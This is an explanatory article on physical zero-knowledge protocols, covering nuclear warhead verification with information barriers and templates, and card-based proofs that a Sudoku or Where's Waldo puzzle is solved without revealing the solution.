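# Physical zero-knowledge protocols: proving facts about puzzles, warheads and hardware without revealing them

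## Zero-knowledge proofs and the problem of inspecting a secret object

A physical zero-knowledge protocol lets one party use objects, such as playing cards, envelopes or neutron detectors, to convince another party that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The idea comes from cryptography, where the parties are computers exchanging messages. One application is the inspection of nuclear warheads. Suppose two states agree to dismantle some of their warheads, and one of them, the host, presents the other's inspector with a closed container that it says holds a warhead. The inspector has to rule out a hoax item, an object presented as a warhead while the real one stays in the arsenal, and the host has to keep the warhead's design secret from the inspector. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser ask whether one person can convince another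 that "this object is a nuclear weapon" without revealing anything beyond the truth of that statement.

The United States and Russia have so far avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers instead of warheads. New START, their last arms treaty, covered only deployed long-range weapons, which totaled 2,893 warheads across both countries at the latest data exchange, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026). Each country probably has more than 5,000 warheads in all, based on figures in AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Limiting the rest (stored, short-range and retired weapons) would require inspectors to check warheads one at a time. The host country worries that this could reveal secrets such as the ratio of explosive yield to mass and miniaturization techniques,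 which Kowitt and colleagues say could help another state build or improve a bomb.

No treaty currently requires warhead inspections of this kind, so the people who design them are preparing for an agreement that has not yet been negotiated. New START expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the presidents of the three countries agreed in November to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals.

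### Interactive proofs and the simulator

An ordinary proof usually reveals more than the truth of its conclusion. For example, writing down the factors of a large number proves that it is not prime, but also reveals the factors. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) asked how much a verifier has to learn, and replaced the written proof with an interactive one, in which a prover and a verifier exchange messages. Both may make random choices, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The model limits the verifier's computing time but not the prover's.

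Such a procedure needs two properties to count as a proof. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover tries, and the *soundness error* is the largest chance that the verifier accepts a false claim. In the formal definition, for a claim n symbols long, the chance of a wrong verdict in either direction must fall below 1/n^k for every constant k once n is large enough. The verifier needs to trust only its own coin tosses, and need not trust the prover or know anything about how it works.

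The third property, *zero knowledge*, protects the prover. The verifier learns only that the claim is true, because it could have produced everything it sees without the prover's secret. This must hold even if the verifier breaks the rules to try to extract more. Cryptographers prove this property by constructing a *simulator*, a procedure that, without the secret, produces what the verifier would see.

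The usual example is the cave in Quisquater, Guillou and Berson's *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*. The cave forks into two passages, and a hidden door joins their far ends. A man named Mick knows the magic words that open the door. He goes in alone and picks a passage. A reporter with a camera then walks to the fork, tosses a coin and calls out which passage Mick must come out of. Mick succeeds forty times in a row. Someone who didn't know the words could succeed only if he was already in the right passage, which would happen half the time on each attempt.

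After Mick refuses to help him, a jealous rival films a fake. He hires an actor who looks like Mick, tosses a coin for each take, and discards every take in which the actor comes out on the wrong side. After about eighty takes he has forty good ones, and a court cannot tell his tape from the genuine one. The rival is the simulator. He never had the magic words, so his tape cannot contain any information about them, and neither can a genuine tape that looks exactly the same.

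The first reporter was still right to be convinced, because he knew that he had tossed the coin fairly and cut nothing from the tape. But he cannot convince others just by showing them the tape. Likewise, the record of an inspection with this property would give a third country no reason to believe the result unless that country also trusted the inspector.

### Repetition and its price

A cheat has an even chance of passing one round of such a test, and repetition makes the chance small. Philippe, Glaser and three co-authors describe a version with marbles in *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of an Institute of Nuclear Materials Management workshop. Alice has two cups and claims that both hold the same number of marbles, X, between 1 and 100. She prepares two buckets that she says each contain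 100 − X marbles. Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket, then counts. If Alice is honest, he finds 100 in both buckets whatever X is, so he learns nothing about X, and a simulator for this protocol only has to write down "100 and 100".

If the cups hold different numbers, x and y, Alice's best plan is to put 100 − x marbles in one bucket and 100 − y in the other and hope that Bob pairs them her way. She succeeds with probability 1/2. Over n independent rounds her chance of never failing is (1/2)^n:

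| Rounds | Chance that a false claim passes every round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 40 | about 1 in 1.1 trillion |

In a one-round comparison, the soundness error is the 50 percent chance that a mismatched pair would pass. The probability that a pair matches after passing also depends on what the inspector believed beforehand. An inspector who started at even odds should put that probability at two in three after one pass. Philippe and colleagues instead write that a pass leaves a 50 percent probability that the two objects are identical, which is an easy misreading of the soundness error.

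Measurements also add noise, which the marble example does not have. Suppose a genuine warhead passes each round with probability 0.99. If the inspector requires twenty passes out of twenty, a genuine warhead fails the inspection about 18 percent of the time. If eighteen passes are enough, the inspector accepts a genuine warhead 99.9 percent of the time, but a false one passes about once in 5,000 attempts instead of once in a million. Lowering the threshold improves completeness but weakens soundness, so the parties would have to negotiate where to set it.

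Repeating a radiation measurement on a warhead twenty times is also expensive, so Philippe and colleagues prefer to test a batch. The host presents 26 supposedly identical items, and the inspector randomly assigns them 26 secretly prepared complements (the counterparts of Alice's buckets). A single fake has a 1 in 26 chance of being paired with the one complement that hides it, so the inspector catches it with 96 percent probability in a single pass. Two identical fakes have a 1 in 325 chance of both going undetected. These chances are much higher than one in a million, but perhaps low enough to deter a state that would face serious consequences if caught.

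Noise also affects secrecy, because two warheads built to the same blueprint are never exactly alike. Philippe and colleagues therefore distinguish *perfect* zero knowledge, where the inspector's observations have exactly the same probability distribution for every object that satisfies the claim, from *statistical* zero knowledge, where the distributions may differ, but by too little for anyone to tell them apart. Both guarantees protect the host only if it follows the procedure and its claim is true. A host that cheats or puts a detector in the wrong place may expose part of the design.

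### Two meanings of "physical zero knowledge"

The term "physical zero-knowledge proof" covers two kinds of procedure, which *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) distinguishes. In older usage, it meant a proof of a logical claim that people carry out with physical tools. For example, a player can use cards to show that she has solved a Sudoku without revealing the solution. Both she and the verifier can see the puzzle, but only she knows the solution. A computer could run an equivalent proof without cards.

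Fisch and colleagues wanted to prove claims about physical objects, such as that two warheads have the same design or that a suspect's DNA does not match a sample from a crime scene. No computer can settle such a claim from a description, because somebody has to measure the object. The prover's advantage is control over who may touch the object and with which instrument. The prover need not know any secret, so a guard who had never seen a blueprint could in principle be the prover.

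In their litmus test example, Alice wants to show Bob that a solution is acidic without revealing how acidic. Bob first checks that her litmus paper works by dipping it into solutions he already knows. After the test the parties destroy the paper completely, since Bob could otherwise study the traces of Alice's solution on it. The procedure's secrecy rests on *physical assumptions* about the objects involved, rather than on a problem being hard to compute. For example, it assumes that the color shows only acid or base, and that nobody can recover anything from the destroyed paper. Bob could still steal the beaker, but Fisch and colleagues consider only adversaries who want to avoid being caught, which seems reasonable for inspectors working inside a foreign weapons facility.

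Anyone can see that the Sudoku in the proof is the one in the newspaper. When a warhead is in a closed container, a successful proof only establishes something about the object tested. The inspector also needs reason to believe that this is the object the claim is about, which cryptography cannot provide.

### Attributes and templates

Before anyone can prove that an object is a warhead, the two sides have to agree on what would count as one. Weapons laboratories have worked on two answers. In an *attribute check* the parties agree on a list of properties and thresholds, such as "more than 2 kg of plutonium", and test each item against the list. Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000), in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control*, discuss a list of six:

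- the presence of plutonium
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which is low in weapons-grade material
- a plutonium mass above a threshold
- the time since the plutonium was last chemically purified
- the presence or absence of plutonium oxide
- a symmetrical arrangement of the plutonium in its container

Kane and colleagues saw little value in checking whether an object's properties fall within agreed ranges, because warhead designs vary so much that ranges wide enough to admit all of them would also admit objects that are not weapons. The most informative properties, such as component dimensions, cannot be checked this way because a useful range for them would itself be secret. Glaser, Barak and Goldston add in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will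 go unnoticed.

*Template matching* avoids the list. The inspector compares a measured signature of the item, such as its gamma-ray spectrum, with that of a *reference item* that both sides already accept as genuine. Because nobody has to state the values, the comparison can be much stricter and can include dimensions. The method depends on the reference being genuine, since a perfect match with a fake shows only that the item is the same fake. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, suggest choosing the reference at random from the weapons deployed on missiles, where a state presumably keeps working warheads. They report a broad consensus that templates suit a treaty under which inspectors measure many items of one type, while attributes suit a mixed collection with common features. Templates are also better suited to a zero-knowledge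 proof, because the claim to prove is that two objects are the same, as with Alice's cups.

### Information barriers

With either method, the raw measurement is secret. The laboratories therefore turned to the *information barrier*, equipment that analyzes the secret data out of sight and shows the inspector only a green or red light. In cryptographic terms, it plays the role of a third party that both sides trust. If both sides could really trust it, the light would amount to a zero-knowledge proof.

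*Certification* is the host's check that the equipment leaks no secrets. *Authentication* is the inspector's check that it measures correctly and that the light reflects what is in the container. Either check is fairly easy alone, according to MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. Doing both is hard because each party wants to be the last to handle the equipment before the measurement. The inspector fears a hidden switch that turns the light green for a hoax item, while the host fears a hidden channel that carries data out. Philippe and colleagues note that most projects end up with equipment supplied by the host, which makes certification simple and authentication extremely hard.

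Ordinary testing cannot assure the inspector that nobody has tampered with the equipment. The INMM workshop paper describes hardware Trojans, malicious changes to a chip that an adversary can introduce during design, manufacture, assembly or shipping. A Trojan may stay inactive until a particular temperature or signal sets it off, so the chip can pass every test. Once the equipment has measured a classified object, the host will generally not let the inspector examine the equipment again. Kowitt and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for digital electronics because a chip may have millions of parts about 50 nanometers across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, and current techniques cannot confirm that nobody has added anything.

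MacArthur and colleagues propose random selection as a partial remedy. The two sides develop the system together, the host certifies several copies, and the inspector picks one to use in the inspection and another to take home and dismantle. If the host has tampered with one of ten copies, there is a one-in-ten chance that the inspector will use that copy in the inspection. If it has tampered with all ten, the inspector will take home a tampered copy, but the inspector's laboratory may not detect a well-made Trojan.

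Philippe and colleagues reverse the arrangement by having the inspector supply the barrier. The host runs the test inside a radio-proof enclosure, commits to the result without yet revealing it, and keeps the equipment. The host can then take the equipment apart before releasing the result. A dishonest inspector could still build a device whose sequence of passes and fails reveals the answer to some other question, one bit at a time.

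Kowitt and colleagues eliminated the chips. Their barrier has about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each around a centimeter across, and only 15 of them carry the raw detector signal. Inspectors could X-ray each part or cut it open. This greatly reduces the inspection work, but someone could still substitute a part in transit, and the detector, cables and power supply would need their own checks.

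Glaser and colleagues went further and proposed never recording the secret. In their neutron protocol, the host gives the detectors a hidden preload, which serves the same purpose as Alice's buckets, so that a matching item produces a result that contains no information. The inspector may then look at all the data. The parties have to trust statements about detectors, neutrons and the custody of objects instead of trusting a computer with a secret.

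Researchers have tested such statements in several ways. Mathematical proofs come first, for puzzles and then for objects, and show what follows if the physical assumptions hold. Computer simulations add the behavior of neutrons in metal. Laboratory experiments use a real detector instead of a simulated one, and tests on weapon-like assemblies use more realistic objects, which again raises the question of where a trustworthy reference comes from. Researchers have also tested the approach in the laboratory on chips and rooms. The design proposals for AI hardware come last and have the least experimental support.

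## Proving with cards and paper that a puzzle is solved

In *Applied Kid Cryptography* (1999), Naor, Naor and Reingold pose a problem about "Where's Waldo?", a picture book in which every page hides a character called Waldo in a crowd. Alice has found him, but Bob doesn't believe her. She wants to convince him without spoiling his search.

The Weizmann Institute's *Applied Kid Cryptography* web pages give a solution that needs only cardboard and paper clips. Alice takes a sheet at least twice as wide and twice as high as the picture, with a small hole in the middle. While Bob looks away, she lays it over the book with the hole over Waldo. Bob then sees Waldo, but no edge of the page. The sheet has to be this large because Waldo may be in a corner, with nearly the whole width of the picture on one side of the hole.

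Alice could cheat by turning to another page, where she already knows Waldo's position. To prevent this, she clips the book open and, after Bob has seen Waldo, covers the hole and pulls the book out while he watches. In another version, Alice cuts Waldo out of a photocopy and shows Bob only the cutting, so she could cheat by bringing a Waldo from a different picture. The Weizmann Institute pages suggest that Bob first print a random pattern on the back of the copy. Alice could not have guessed the pattern, so a cutting with that pattern on the back must come from Bob's copy. The pattern has to be regular, or Bob could use it to work out which part of the page the cutting came from.

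Both versions leak a little information, as the Weizmann Institute pages acknowledge. Bob also sees Waldo's immediate surroundings and can search the page for them later. A simulator that didn't know where Waldo was could not produce that view, so the proof is not strictly zero knowledge. A retelling in Scientific American's *Where's Waldo?* reduces the leak by cutting the hole to the outline of Waldo's face.

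### The card protocol for Sudoku

A Sudoku player fills a 9×9 grid so that each row, each column and each of nine 3×3 boxes contains every number from 1 to 9. Cryptographers already knew that a computer could prove in zero knowledge that it had a solution, because a general method covers every problem whose solutions are easy to check. In *Cryptographic and Physical Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems for Solutions of Sudoku Puzzles* (2007), Gradwohl, Naor and colleagues wanted a proof that people could carry out by hand and understand without trusting a computer.

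Their main protocol is easier to follow on a 4×4 grid with 2×2 boxes and the numbers 1 to 4. Both players see the puzzle on the left, and only Alice, the prover, knows the solution on the right:

```
 . 2 | . 4        1 2 | 3 4
 3 . | . .        3 4 | 1 2
-----+-----      -----+-----
 . . | . 3        2 1 | 4 3
 4 . | 2 .        4 3 | 2 1
```

1. Alice puts three cards on every cell, 48 in all. On the six cells with printed clues, the cards lie face up and show the clue. On each of the ten blanks she puts three face-down copies of the number in her solution.
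2. For every cell, Bob decides at random which of the three cards goes to the packet for its row, which to the packet for its column and which to the packet for its box. This produces 12 packets of four cards.
3. Alice turns any face-up cards over and shuffles each packet separately.
4. Bob opens the packets. He accepts if every one contains a 1, a 2, a 3 and a 4.

The proof for a full-size Sudoku takes 243 cards and 27 shuffles. The Weizmann Institute's *Demonstration of Zero-Knowledge Proof for Sudoku* shows the whole procedure in photographs, using several ordinary decks of cards.

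The protocol is complete, meaning that Bob accepts with probability 1 if Alice has a solution. The three cards she places on each cell are identical, so it doesn't matter how Bob distributes them. Each packet receives one card from every cell of its row, column or box, and in a correct solution those cells hold 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The protocol is zero-knowledge because a simulator without the solution can reproduce what Bob sees: twelve packets, each with the numbers 1 to 4 in random order. The simulator puts arbitrary cards on the blanks and lets Bob distribute them. Before handing over the packets, it swaps each one for a shuffled packet of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Gradwohl and colleagues compare this to cutting the swap out of a film, much as the jealous rival cut the failed takes from his tape of the cave. The swap works however Bob distributes the cards, so he gains nothing by not choosing at random.

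The protocol also shows that Alice knows a solution, not just that one exists. Anyone who turned over her cards at the end of step 1 could read the solution from them, so a prover who passes reliably must have known it. Cryptographers call such a protocol a *proof of knowledge*.

### A cheating attempt

Suppose that Alice has no solution. If she puts three identical cards on every cell, the grid is complete but wrong, so some row, column or box repeats a number, and Bob will find the repeat in its packet whatever he does. She therefore has to mix the cards on some cell, so that its row and its column, for example, receive different numbers. She must mix more than one cell, because the 48 cards must include exactly twelve of each number and a single mixed cell would upset that count.

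The following puzzle has no solution:

```
 . 2 | 3 4
 1 4 | . 2
-----+-----
 2 1 | 4 3
 4 3 | 2 1
```

The blank in the first row needs a 1 to complete its row, but a 3 to complete its column and its box. The blank in the second row needs a 3 for its row and a 1 for its column and box. Alice's best plan is to put the cards 1, 3, 3 on the first blank and 3, 1, 1 on the second, and hope that Bob sends the 1 from the first blank and the 3 from the second to their rows. Each happens independently with probability 1/3, so Alice passes with probability 1/9. If Bob sends the 1 from the first blank to the column instead, the first row's packet contains 3, 2, 3, 4 and the first column's contains 1, 1, 2, 4, and Bob can catch her from either packet.

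Bob could see at a glance that this particular puzzle has no solution. If it had more blanks, he might not see this so easily, but Alice's odds with two such mixed cells would be the same. Gradwohl and colleagues check the other ways of placing two mixed cells, such as in the same row or in the same row and box, and find that none passes more often. They argue that mixing more cells doesn't help either, so the soundness error is 1/9.

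### Reducing the error

One in nine is a high chance for a cheat. Seven rounds reduce it to 1 in 4,782,969, but for a full-size puzzle they take 189 shuffles. Gradwohl and colleagues therefore looked for versions that need less work or have a smaller error:

| Version (9×9 puzzle) | Cards | Shuffles | Soundness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card per cell | 81 | 9 | 2/3 |
| Scissors and paper | none | 9 | 2/3 |
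| Three cards per cell | 243 | 27 | 1/9 |
| Three cards per cell, merged packets | 243 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Three cards per cell, merged packets | 243 | 1 | 5/9 |
| Cards in guaranteed triplicate | 81 special cards | 27 | 0 |

Pinkas (2007), in slides with the same title as the paper, lists the version with one card per cell. Its error is 2/3 if Bob chooses at random to check only the rows, only the columns or only the boxes, because a wrong grid fails at least one of these checks and he catches a cheat at least a third of the time. Three rounds of this version take as many shuffles as one round with three cards per cell, but they leave an error of 8/27, or about 30 percent, instead of 11 percent.

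The scissors version applies the same three-way choice to a sheet of paper. Alice writes each clue on the back of its cell, where Bob can check it, and her solution on the front, where he can't see it. If Bob chooses rows, she cuts out each row, cuts it into cells, and shuffles those cells before handing them over. Without the clues on the back, Alice could solve a different puzzle that has the same clues in every row, column and box but in different places.

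To use fewer shuffles, Bob can mark each packet with a random number from 0 to c − 1. The players ignore packets marked 0. Alice puts the packets that share a nonzero mark into one pile and shuffles it, and Bob checks that each number appears as many times as there are packets in the pile. This takes c − 1 shuffles, and the error is at most 1/9 + 8/(9c). (For a single shuffle, Gradwohl and colleagues give 4/9 in their text, but their formula gives 5/9.) The error grows partly because Bob may leave a bad packet unchecked, and partly because two bad packets can cancel out. In the example above, the packets 3, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 1, 2, 4 together contain exactly two of each number, so Bob would notice nothing if they ended up in the same pile.

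Cancellation does even more damage in the protocol that uses scissors. If Alice writes her solution on k sheets of different colors and Bob assigns each sheet at random to the row, column or box check, a wrong solution passes with probability (2/3)^k, and about six more sheets make this chance ten times smaller. If the sheets are all the same color and Alice shuffles matching rows together, she can cheat by preparing two kinds of wrong solution whose mistakes cancel out. Her chance of passing then shrinks no faster than 1/√k, so making it ten times smaller takes at least about a hundred times as many sheets.

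To eliminate the error, the players need a guarantee that the three cards on each cell are identical. A newspaper could supply scratch-off cards in joined triples, with a tear-off label that shows the number under all three coatings. Alice could also represent each number by a color and hide a disc of that color under a scratch-off coating. Bob then cuts the disc into three equal parts at an angle of his choice. If Alice used two colors, at least one part will almost certainly show both. In the scissors version, the players could use a copier they both trust. Each method replaces a known chance of being fooled with an assumption about the newspaper, the disc or the copier. Other researchers later removed the error with ordinary cards by returning the cards to their cells after each check, as Tanaka, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Only Two Shuffles Perform Card-Based Zero-Knowledge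 Proof for Sudoku of Any Size*.

### Envelopes and scratch-off cards as commitments

A face-down card is a simple form of what cryptographers call a *commitment*. It is *hiding* because Bob cannot yet see the value Alice has fixed, and *binding* because she cannot change that value before revealing it.

Textbooks often illustrate the idea with a sealed envelope that Alice hands to Bob. In *Basing Cryptographic Protocols on Tamper-Evident Seals*, Moran and Naor point out that an ordinary envelope is not enough, because Bob can tear it open. A locked box would work only if nobody could ever open it without the key. They require only a *tamper-evident seal*, which hides its contents while it is intact. Anyone may be able to break the seal, but the person who made it will notice when she sees it again. A scratch-off lottery card is tamper-evident in this way, since nobody can read it without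 leaving a visible scratch. Moran and Naor even allow for a maker who can change the contents and reseal the container.

To commit to a bit (a 0 or a 1) with such envelopes, the players reverse the obvious roles:

1. Bob seals two 0s and two 1s in four envelopes and gives them to Alice in random order.
2. Alice opens three at random and checks that they are not all the same. She can now work out the number in the fourth, which stays sealed. Bob can't, because he doesn't know which one she kept.
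3. Alice tells Bob whether her bit is the same as the number in the sealed envelope. This commits her.
4. To reveal the bit, she announces it and returns the envelope. Bob checks the seal, opens it and compares.

To change her bit after step 3, Alice would need a sealed envelope with the other number in it. She could secretly leave two envelopes sealed in step 2 and hope they hold different numbers, but she couldn't tell which was which without breaking a seal.

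Bob can cheat more effectively by sealing three 1s and one 0. With probability 1/4, Alice keeps the 0, opens three 1s and catches him. Otherwise Bob knows she kept a 1, and her answer in step 3 tells him her bit, so one round fails to protect her with probability 3/4. Moran and Naor prove that combining many rounds can make this probability as small as the players like, but Gradwohl and colleagues consider the number of repetitions too large for people to carry out. This is one reason their Sudoku players sit in the same room, where Alice can see that Bob doesn't look at her cards and Bob can see that she doesn't change them.

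Because only Bob makes and checks seals in this scheme, it suits cases where Bob is a government that might be able to open a citizen's seals unnoticed. *Several Weak Bit-Commitments Using Seal-Once Tamper-Evident Devices* (Boureanu and Vaudenay, 2012) later presented commitments that put the strength on the sender's side instead.

Moran and Naor also worked out which tasks each kind of seal makes possible against opponents with unlimited computing power. Besides commitment, the tasks included coin tossing between people who don't trust each other, in which a cheat may spoil a toss but can't steer it. Another was *oblivious transfer*, in which Bob learns one of Alice's two bits and Alice doesn't find out which. Oblivious transfer is enough to build any joint computation on secret inputs.

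| Objects available | Coin toss | Commitment | Oblivious transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | no | no | no |
| Numbered boxes with weak locks | yes | no | no |
| Numbered envelopes | yes | yes | no |
| Identical-looking boxes with weak locks | yes | yes | yes |

An honest person can open a weak lock only after its maker unlocks it, but a cheat can pick it, leaving traces. An envelope, which anyone can open, is more useful than a numbered box with a weak lock. In the four-envelope scheme, for example, Alice has to open three envelopes without Bob knowing which. If he had to unlock them for her, he would know. More generally, with numbered boxes the sender of a commitment can work out everything that an honest receiver knows about her bit. Either the receiver can already tell the bit from that information, or the sender can find a false answer that the receiver will accept.

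When the containers look identical, their holder can also shuffle them so that the maker loses track of which is which. The Sudoku protocol relies on such a shuffle to hide which cell each card came from. Making the containers indistinguishable is also the hardest property to manufacture. Moran and Naor write in *Polling with Physical Envelopes* that a secure physical version of indistinguishable envelopes seems very hard to devise.

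They therefore use distinguishable containers in that paper, which is about polls on embarrassing questions. In one design, the pollster prints a scratch-off card with two rows, each with "Yes" under one spot and "No" under the other. The respondent scratches one random spot in each row, then scratches the other spot in a row that shows the answer she doesn't want. If both rows show the same answer, she does this to either one. The remaining row shows her preferred answer three times out of four. She can always deny that it does, because the pollster can't tell which spots she scratched first. The pollster can still estimate the overall result, since he knows the odds.

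### What the proofs assume

If the cards and seals behave as specified, the proofs hold even against someone with unlimited computing power, unlike the computer protocols for Sudoku in the same 2007 paper. But the card proof does not show that real cards, seals and people meet the specification, and if they don't, the proof can fail completely.

The check depends on Bob choosing at random in step 2. If he always sends the top card to the row, Alice can put the odd card on top of both blanks in the unsolvable puzzle and pass every time. People are poor at choosing at random, and even a tossed coin lands on the side it started on about 51 percent of the time, according to research that Moran and Naor cite. A bias that small would barely change the odds of 1 in 9.

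The shuffle protects Alice only if Bob can't follow a card through it. *NP-Completeness and Physical Zero-Knowledge Proof of Hotaru Beam* (Otsuji, Fulla and Fukunaga, 2026), which gives a card proof for another logic puzzle, has the players take turns shifting the cards until nobody can realistically keep track. The number of turns needed depends on who is watching. Bob, in turn, has to be sure that the packets he opens are the ones he put together. A prover skilled at sleight of hand could pass without a solution by swapping each packet for a prepared one, as the simulator does.

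Like Fisch and colleagues, Gradwohl and colleagues assume that neither player wants to be caught cheating. Bob could turn over all the cards at the start. Alice would know that he had cheated, but he would have her solution.

Moran and Naor point out that a pollster could print scratch-off cards with a light-sensitive dye that darkens once exposed, and so learn which spot the respondent scratched first. They correctly class this as an attack on the model, not on the protocol, but that distinction would not help the respondent. They also cannot predict, without experimental data, whether people will follow the instructions correctly.

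Johnston and Warner (2006) judged in *Anti-Evidence Seals* that the commercial tamper-indicating seals of the time were far too easy to spoof, although they thought that much better ones were possible. A proof that assumes tamper-evident seals would still be mathematically valid, but it would not apply to an envelope closed with one of the seals they criticized.

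## Shuffles, card counts and later puzzle proofs

The Sudoku proof of 2007 gives a cheat a 1 in 9 chance of going undetected because she can put different cards on the same cell. Using one card per cell would prevent this, but the players would have to check the same card in its row, column and box. After each check, they would have to return the card to its cell without Bob learning what it shows. Cryptographers developed the shuffles for this while working on another use of cards, computing something from people's secret inputs.

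### The five-card trick

The first such protocol was Bert den Boer's five-card trick of 1989. *AND Protocols Using Only Uniform Shuffles* (Ruangwises and Itoh, 2018) introduces it with Alice and Bob, who want to know whether they like each other, though neither wants to confess first. Each has a secret bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and they want to compute the AND, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. Under any protocol, a player whose bit is 1 can work out the other's bit from the answer, but a player whose bit is 0 should learn nothing about it.

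Alice and Bob use three black cards (B) and two red ones (R) with identical backs. Each player takes one card of each color, and the third black card lies face down in the middle. Alice puts her cards on the left, as RB for 1 or BR for 0. Bob puts his on the right, as BR for 1 or RB for 0.

| Alice | Bob | Cards on the table | Red cards, if the row is closed into a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | R B B B R | next to each other |
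| 1 | 0 | R B B R B | apart |
| 0 | 1 | B R B B R | apart |
| 0 | 0 | B R B R B | apart |

The players stack the cards and make a *random cut*, which moves a random number of cards from the top to the bottom. This keeps the order around the ring but hides where the row began. Then they turn all the cards over. If the red cards are next to each other in the ring, the answer is 1.

The last three rows of the table are the same ring with different starting points. After a uniformly random cut, each of the five starting points is equally likely, so the final order has the same distribution in all three cases. A simulator given only the answer could lay out the right ring, cut it and show the result. The middle card is essential because without it, two 0s would give BRRB and two 1s would give RBBR, which are the same ring.

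### The six-card AND and the random bisection cut

The five-card trick ends with the answer face up, so the players cannot use it as a secret input to a further computation. Earlier protocols that left the answer face down needed 8 to 12 cards and, on average, at least two attempts. In 2009 Mizuki and Sone managed it with six cards and one attempt. Ueda, Nishimura and colleagues (2016), in *How to Implement a Random Bisection Cut*, describe the procedure, in which both players now write 1 as RB and 0 as BR:

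1. Alice and Bob each put down a face-down pair for their bit. Between them they put a third pair, BR, which stands for 0.
2. They form two packets. The first contains Alice's first card and the 0 pair, and the second contains Alice's second card and Bob's pair.
3. They swap the packets or leave them as they are, each with probability 1/2, so that nobody knows which happened. This is the *random bisection cut*.
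4. They turn over Alice's card in each packet. One is black and one is red. The pair that traveled with the black card is the answer, still face down.

If Alice's bit is 0, her first card is black, and it stays with the 0 pair. If her bit is 1, her second card is black, and it stays with Bob's pair. Both results are correct, since 0 AND b is 0, and 1 AND b is b. The players are equally likely to see the black card in the left or the right packet whatever the bits are, so step 4 reveals nothing about them.

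Swapping the two cards of a pair turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which computes NOT. With AND, NOT and a way to copy a face-down pair, people can evaluate any logical circuit by hand.

### Checking a row and putting it back

The *pile-scramble shuffle* extends the bisection cut to any number of piles. The players put equal-sized piles of cards into identical envelopes and mix the envelopes. The piles end up in random order, but the cards within each pile stay together. Ono and Ruangwises credit this shuffle to Ishikawa and colleagues (2015) in *A Complexity Hierarchy of Shuffles in Card-Based Protocols* (2026).

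Sasaki, Mizuki and Sone (2018), in *Card-Based Zero-Knowledge Proof for Sudoku*, used it to check that a row contains every number once without disturbing the row. Suppose that a row of a 4×4 Sudoku contains 2, 1, 4, 3. All cards are face down unless the steps mention otherwise, and the diagram shows what is on their faces:

```
              start      first scramble   second scramble   sorted
row cards    2 1 4 3        4 2 3 1           1 3 2 4       2 1 4 3
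helpers      1 2 3 4        3 1 4 2           2 4 1 3       1 2 3 4
```

1. The players put helper cards numbered 1 to 4 under the row, in order, and turn them face down.
2. They put each column of two cards into an envelope and scramble the envelopes.
3. They turn over the row cards. Bob sees 4, 2, 3, 1 and checks that every number appears once.
4. They turn the row cards face down and scramble the columns again.
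5. They turn over the helpers, which show 2, 4, 1, 3, and sort the columns by them. The row cards are now back in their original cells.

The second scramble prevents Bob from matching the two sets of numbers. If the players opened the helpers directly after step 3, he would see that the 4 lay above helper 3 and must belong in the third cell. With the second scramble, he sees two independent random orders of the numbers 1 to 4, which a simulator can produce without the solution.

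### One card per cell

To prove that she has a solution, Alice puts one face-down card on every cell, and Bob watches her place the cards for the printed clues. The players then apply the check to every row, column and box. The cards return to their cells each time, so Bob checks the same card in its row, column and box.

This removes the soundness error. In the unsolvable puzzle of the previous section, one blank needed a 1 for its row and a 3 for its column. With only one card to place there, Alice fails the column check if she uses the 1 and the row check if she uses the 3. In general, a wrong grid repeats a number in some row, column or box, and the check of that row, column or box always exposes it. Soundness no longer depends on how well Bob makes random choices, because he makes none.

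A full-size puzzle takes 90 cards, including 81 for the cells and nine helpers. Each row and column needs two shuffles. Each box needs only one, because the boxes come last and their cards don't have to be restored. The total is 45 shuffles, compared with 189 for seven rounds of the 2007 protocol, which still leave a small chance of error.

The grid contains nine copies of each number, but a standard deck has 52 different cards and two jokers, so the players would need nine identical decks. Ruangwises (2021), in *Two Standard Decks of Playing Cards are Sufficient for a ZKP*, reduced this to two. His protocol uses a different set of nine cards for each box and checks the boxes as before. To check the rows, Alice has to show that the 1s in two neighboring boxes lie in different rows, and do the same for every other number and pair of neighboring boxes. She secretly marks the two 1s with helper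 cards. The players then shuffle the rows and columns of the two boxes and open only the marked cards. Bob sees two 1s in different rows but, because of the shuffle, doesn't learn which rows they came from. The whole protocol takes 322 shuffles.

| Protocol (9×9 puzzle) | Cards | Shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Three cards per cell (2007), one round | 243 | 27 |
| Sasaki and colleagues, fewest cards | 90 | 45 |
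| Sasaki and colleagues, fewest shuffles | 243 | 28 |
| Ruangwises, two standard decks | 108 | 322 |
| Ruangwises, with 12 more cards | 120 | 108 |
| Two UNO decks (2023) | 117 | 16 |
| Tanaka and colleagues, simpler version | 324 | 3 |
| Tanaka and colleagues, fewest shuffles | 324 | 2 |

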